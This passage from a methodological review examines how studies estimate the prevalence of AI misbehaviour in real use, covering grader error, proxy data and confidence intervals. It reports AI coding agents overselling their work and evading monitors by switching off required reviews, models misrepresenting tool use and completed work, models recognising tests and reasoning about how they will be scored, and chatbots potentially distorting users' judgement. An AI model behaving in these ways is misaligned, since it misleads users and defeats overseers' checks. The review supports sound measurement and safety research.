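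To measure the effect of the prefixes, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated responses to GPT-5.2 conversations with its simulated responses to GPT-5.4 conversations. The model and environment were the same, so only the prefixes could cause a difference. To measure the effect of the environment, they compared the simulated responses to GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.4's real responses. Both sets used the same kind of prefixes, so any difference had to come from the simulation.

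The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The 21-fold error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated responses with different software from the live product, which they have since changed. The two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the simulation was realistic.

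Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, programs and networks outside the conversation. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had a language model imitate the results of the agent's commands. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past results and read-only access to network services. Another language model was shown pairs of real and simulated continuations and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulating model lacked these aids and in 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

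### The same graders on both sides

The same GPT-5 graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so agreement between them does not show that either is correct. If the developer in the running example forecast a flag rate of 1.4% for next month and then observed 1.4%, the forecast would match the flag rate exactly even though the true prevalence was 0.5%.

False alarms that occur in both simulation and deployment can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the simulation contains 50 real cases per 100,000 responses and deployment contains 150, an error factor of 3. If the grader wrongly flags 100 honest responses per 100,000 in both, the measured rates are 150 and 250, and the measured error factor is only 1.7.

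Williams and colleagues did not correct the rates for the graders' errors, which could be much larger than the sampling error. With about 700,000 conversations, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of roughly 247 to 271 per 100,000 for misrepresented work. By reading 200 randomly chosen flags in that category, people could estimate the share that are correct to within about seven percentage points. That would measure the false alarms but not the cases the grader missed.

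### How often models took each kind of data for a test

Williams and colleagues used three measures of how readily GPT-5.2 recognises a test. They asked a fresh copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how somebody would check or score its response).

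| Measure | Real traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

All three rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. Real conversations mistaken for tests mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Regenerated responses would therefore be a better source than traditional tests for proxy positives that resemble spontaneous misbehaviour. At these rates, however, 100,000 regenerated responses would contain only a few hundred positives of even the most common kinds.

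### WildChat as a public substitute

The researchers also made predictions from WildChat, an older, public set of conversations that outside auditors can use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, these predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat predictions were correct about which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

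In a fuller analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) regenerated the last response in about 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of five OpenAI models and graded the results for 19 categories. The average error was again roughly threefold, but the range containing 95% of the predictions extended to a factor of 11 in either direction. If a WildChat estimate is 0.1%, errors of that size would put the rate in real traffic anywhere from about 0.009% to 1.1%. Such estimates are accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to show whether a behaviour's rate has doubled.

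Predictions were much worse for six categories related to agents' work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. They must have calculated this ratio differently from the threefold average, because errors that large in a third of the categories would make the average much higher. A few rates close to zero may account for most of the ratio. The poor fit is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

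Auditors outside the company usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error factor for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. These error factors leave out any mistakes the grader made on both sides of the comparison.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 flagged anything misaligned in their responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out such a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

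### Severe misconduct by coding agents

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research group Transluce, covers two behaviours in about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. "Overselling" means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's own work without permission, for example by switching off a required review. A case is severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences.

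| Behaviour | Sessions | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling, SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Monitor evasion, SWE-chat | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Overselling, Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, Transluce's own | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The judge was Claude Opus 5, following detailed written rules. To develop the rules, the researchers ran the judge on 100 random sessions, read some of those it had marked severe, and compared its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict, reviewed the disagreements and revised the rules again. Transluce made a serious effort to remove false positives, but it reports no TPR or FPR and does not correct the counts.

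If no session contained severe misconduct, false positive rates of 1.9% for monitor evasion and 1.8% for overselling would produce the entire SWE-chat figures of about 95 and 86 sessions. Checking 100 random sessions cannot rule this out, because even if the judge had made no false severe verdicts among them, the false positive rate could be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate was below 0.2% would take about 1,500 negative sessions with no false severe verdicts.

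Transluce's own sessions provide better evidence. At a false positive rate of 1.9%, the judge would have marked about 70 of them as severe monitor evasion, but it marked at most one. At a rate of 1.8%, it would have marked about 65 as severe overselling, but it marked at most five. False positives could therefore explain the SWE-chat figures only if they were far more common on SWE-chat than on Transluce's sessions.

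Some difference of this kind is plausible. A session without review rules is unlikely to be wrongly judged as monitor evasion, and Transluce notes that many sessions had no such rules. Some SWE-chat users also seemed to accept the agents' shortcuts, which makes it harder to decide whether a bypass was unauthorised. Transluce has published the data, so outsiders could settle much of the question by reading the roughly 180 severe cases.

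The judge could also have missed cases. Its instructions were to mark a case severe only on strong evidence in the transcript and to treat anything unknown as not severe. Transluce had difficulty detecting lies by omission, such as calling work ready to merge without mentioning that a required review never happened. With few false positives to offset any missed cases, the true rate could be higher than the published one.

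The cases were also concentrated among a few people. One user accounted for 41 of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules. An ordinary 95% interval, which treats sessions as independent, runs from about 1.5% to 2.3%. The cases from all other users amount to about 1.1% of sessions, which is below that interval. An interval for coding agents in general should be computed by resampling whole users rather than individual sessions, and it would be much wider.

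### AI-modified text in scientific papers

*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated what share of the sentences in about 1.1 million papers had been substantially modified by language models. It is the closest published example of a template fit with simulated data, although it measures people's use of AI rather than AI behaviour.

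The negatives came from papers published in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. To create positives, the researchers had a language model reduce paragraphs from human-written papers to outlines and then write paragraphs from the outlines. This kept the subject matter the same and imitated one way scientists might use such a tool.

Instead of sorting classifier scores into bins, they recorded which words each sentence contained. Let p_t be the share of human sentences that contain word t. The model gives a sentence x the probability

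P(x) = product of p_t over the words present × product of (1 − p_t) over the words absent,

and a similar probability Q(x) based on the AI-modified sentences. P and Q then take the place of the two templates in the mixture likelihood, with the simplifying assumption that words occur independently within each class.

The researchers tested the fit on mixtures of human text from 2022 and AI-modified text, with a true AI-modified share of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% and 30,000 sentences each time. The error was always below 3.5 percentage points. The human text was at least a year newer than the text behind the template, so the test allowed for some change in how people write. However, the AI-modified text had to be simulated too, because ChatGPT did not yet exist, so the test could not show whether it resembled the text that scientists later produced with ChatGPT, especially after editing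 it themselves.

For abstracts in computer science, the estimate reached 22.5% in September 2024, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 21.7% to 23.3%. In mathematics it was 7.7%. The estimates for November 2022 provide a useful check, because ChatGPT appeared only on the last day of that month and the true share should have been close to zero:

| Field | Estimate for November 2022 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
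| Computer science | 2.4% | 2.1% to 2.7% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 2.1% to 2.9% |
| Electrical engineering | 2.9% | 2.3% to 3.5% |
| Nature journals | 3.4% | 2.8% to 4.0% |

Every interval excludes zero, so they account for sampling error but not for the method's bias. Liang and colleagues say that the method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones. An excess of two or three percentage points matters little when the estimate is 22.5%, but it would be several times the true rate of a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.5%.

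Liang and colleagues also found that fixing small language errors with an AI tool raised the estimate by only about one point, so light proofreading cannot explain the increase. In a hand check of 200 computer science papers from February 2024, only two disclosed the use of a language model, so counting disclosures would have given a far lower rate than the fitted estimate.

### Language models in crowd work

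Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) compared several corrections on the same data in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They paid 168 people on Prolific to summarise medical abstracts and estimated how many had used a language model. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before such tools were common and on 1,440 summaries from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

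| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 33.3% | 25.9% to 40.1% |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | 35.2% | 29.8% to 40.6% |
| Adjusted count | 35.4% | 27.8% to 43.0% |

The close agreement is little evidence for or against mismatch, because all three methods depend on the same classifier and proxy data. The adjusted count hardly differs from the raw count because the classifier made almost no errors on its proxy data. Veselovsky and colleagues also took the error rates from the training data, which probably made those rates too low.

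The workers' keystrokes provided some independent evidence. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of the others. This supports the classifier, since it had no information about copying. But if none of the workers who avoided copying had used a language model, the FPR would be 9%. With a TPR of 96.5%, the lowest the researchers saw in validation, the adjusted count would then fall to about 28%. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also flagged fewer summaries than the classifier did, at 28.5%.

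In a second experiment, with 720 people, the researchers compared the classifier with self-reports and with strict rules based on impossible typing speeds and traces of the ChatGPT interface. Among people who received no special instructions or restrictions, the average classifier probability implied that 27.6% used a language model, while 15.8% admitted using one. The rules caught 10.9%, which the researchers regard as a lower bound. Across the whole experiment, only 11 of the 31 people caught by the rules admitted using a language model, so the self-reports were too low.

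### Sensitive conversations and influence on users

Developers have also begun to publish estimates of how often users discuss mental health crises with chatbots, and how often a chatbot might harm users' judgement. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so OpenAI's 2025 estimates from the first section correspond to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

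OpenAI does not give a TPR or FPR that readers could use to correct these figures. An error of 0.01 percentage points would add or remove about 80,000 people. False alarms can also accumulate across each user's messages. Suppose the system counts anyone with at least one flagged message, and a typical user sends 50 messages a week. If the classifier wrongly flagged one message in 71,000, it would flag about 0.07% of users even if none of them showed signs of psychosis or mania. That is the same percentage OpenAI estimates for those conditions. OpenAI may count users differently, but the calculation shows how low a message classifier's FPR would have to be.

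OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also estimates that an updated model gave responses that fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often across several mental health topics. As in any comparison over time, a constant rate of false alarms would make the reduction look too small, and failures that had become harder to recognise would make it look too large. OpenAI also reports that mental health clinicians found improvements when they graded responses in tests. Clinicians are less likely to make the same mistakes as an automated grader, but their grades do not measure the rate in ordinary use.

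*Who's in Charge?*, a study of disempowerment by Claude's developer, Anthropic, covers 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* defines the severe form as influence so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the user's judgement. The study measures the potential for this to happen, since a transcript alone rarely shows what a user later believed or did. The first two columns below give the severe rates by type, as listed in The Decoder's *Daddy, Master, Guru*. The third column gives the number of negative conversations that people would have to check, finding no false flags, to show with 95% confidence that false positives could not account for the whole rate.

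| Potential for | Severe rate | Negatives to check |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted picture of reality | 1 in 1,300 | 3,900 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 6,300 |
| Actions against the user's own values | 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 |

Sampling error is negligible here. The first rate corresponds to about 1,150 conversations, so its standard error is about 3% of the estimate, but the classifier's errors could be much larger. According to The Slow AI, a newsletter, the classifiers agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. For a rare behaviour, this is weak evidence of accuracy, because a classifier that never flagged anything would agree even more often on a random sample. High agreement would be stronger evidence on a sample with many severe cases.

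Privacy makes those rates harder to measure. In an appendix to another study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic says it compared Claude's labels with human ones on conversations that users had agreed to share, for example by sending feedback or reporting a bug. Users may be more likely to share them after an unusual or unsatisfactory response, so these conversations may not be typical.

### The studies compared

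The table lists how each study arrived at its figures and what its authors checked them against.

| Study | Quantity and unit | Classifier | Proxy data | Correction for classifier errors | Interval | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 20 kinds of misbehaviour, per response | GPT-5 graders | Regenerated responses to recent conversations | None | Sampling error | Later traffic, same graders |
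| Sheahan and Carroll | 19 kinds of misbehaviour, per response | GPT-5 grader | Regenerated responses to WildChat conversations | None | Spread of errors across predictions | Real traffic, same kind of grader |
| Transluce | Severe overselling and monitor evasion, per session | Claude Opus 5 | None; rules refined on real sessions | None | Sampling error | Spot checks and a small hand-labelled set |
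| Liang and colleagues | AI-modified text, per sentence | Word frequencies | Older papers and simulated AI text | Mixture fit | Bootstrap | Known mixtures and papers from before ChatGPT |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Use of a language model, per summary | Fine-tuned language model | Older summaries and generated ones | Adjusted count and calibrated average | 95% intervals | Keystrokes, self-reports and GPTZero |
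| OpenAI | Signs of mental health crises, per user and per message | Detection under OpenAI's own definitions | None stated | None stated | None stated | Clinicians graded responses, not the rates |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Potential for disempowerment, per conversation | Automated classifiers | None stated | None stated | None stated | Agreement with human labels |
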